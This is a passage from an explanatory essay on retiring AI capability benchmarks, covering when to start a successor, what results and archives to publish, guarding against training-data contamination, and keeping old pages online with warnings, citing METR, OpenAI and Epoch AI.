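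Work on a successor has to begin well before the old benchmark fails. METR released its next suite nine months after reporting that the old one was nearly saturated. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost sixfold in nine months. An evaluator with a similar schedule should therefore start when the best system's horizon is still a sixth of the benchmark's ceiling. Announcing the conditions for retirement in advance also helps, because developers who score well on a benchmark have a reason to keep it.

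### What to publish when a series ends

When a benchmark no longer fits stronger systems, the evaluator should state the date, the reason and which earlier comparisons are still valid. Which ones are valid depends on the reason. METR's measurement ceiling affects systems with time horizons near or above 16 hours but doesn't change the order of much weaker ones. Leaked answers can distort any score, even a low one, from a model whose training data included them.

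Anyone who later wants to correct or link the old results will need the outcome of every attempt, a list of faulty tasks with the reasons, and a record of the passes that reviewers rejected. The same archive should contain the scaffold's code and the specification of the set-up. Final scores above the ceiling should appear as lower limits. If the benchmark has a successor, the archive should also include results for several systems on both versions.

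Publishing the tasks lets others check the work, but models may learn the answers. OpenAI recommends protecting public benchmark files with passwords and honouring canary strings, which are unique markers showing that a file should be left out of training data. A safer compromise is to publish most of the tasks and keep a random sample private. The evaluator can then run a future system on the private sample to link its results to the old series.

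The old page should stay online with a visible warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still describes the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Epoch also explains there that its runs use 484 of the 500 tasks and that it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a reader who finds an old score on the page can see at least two reasons why it may not match a newer one.
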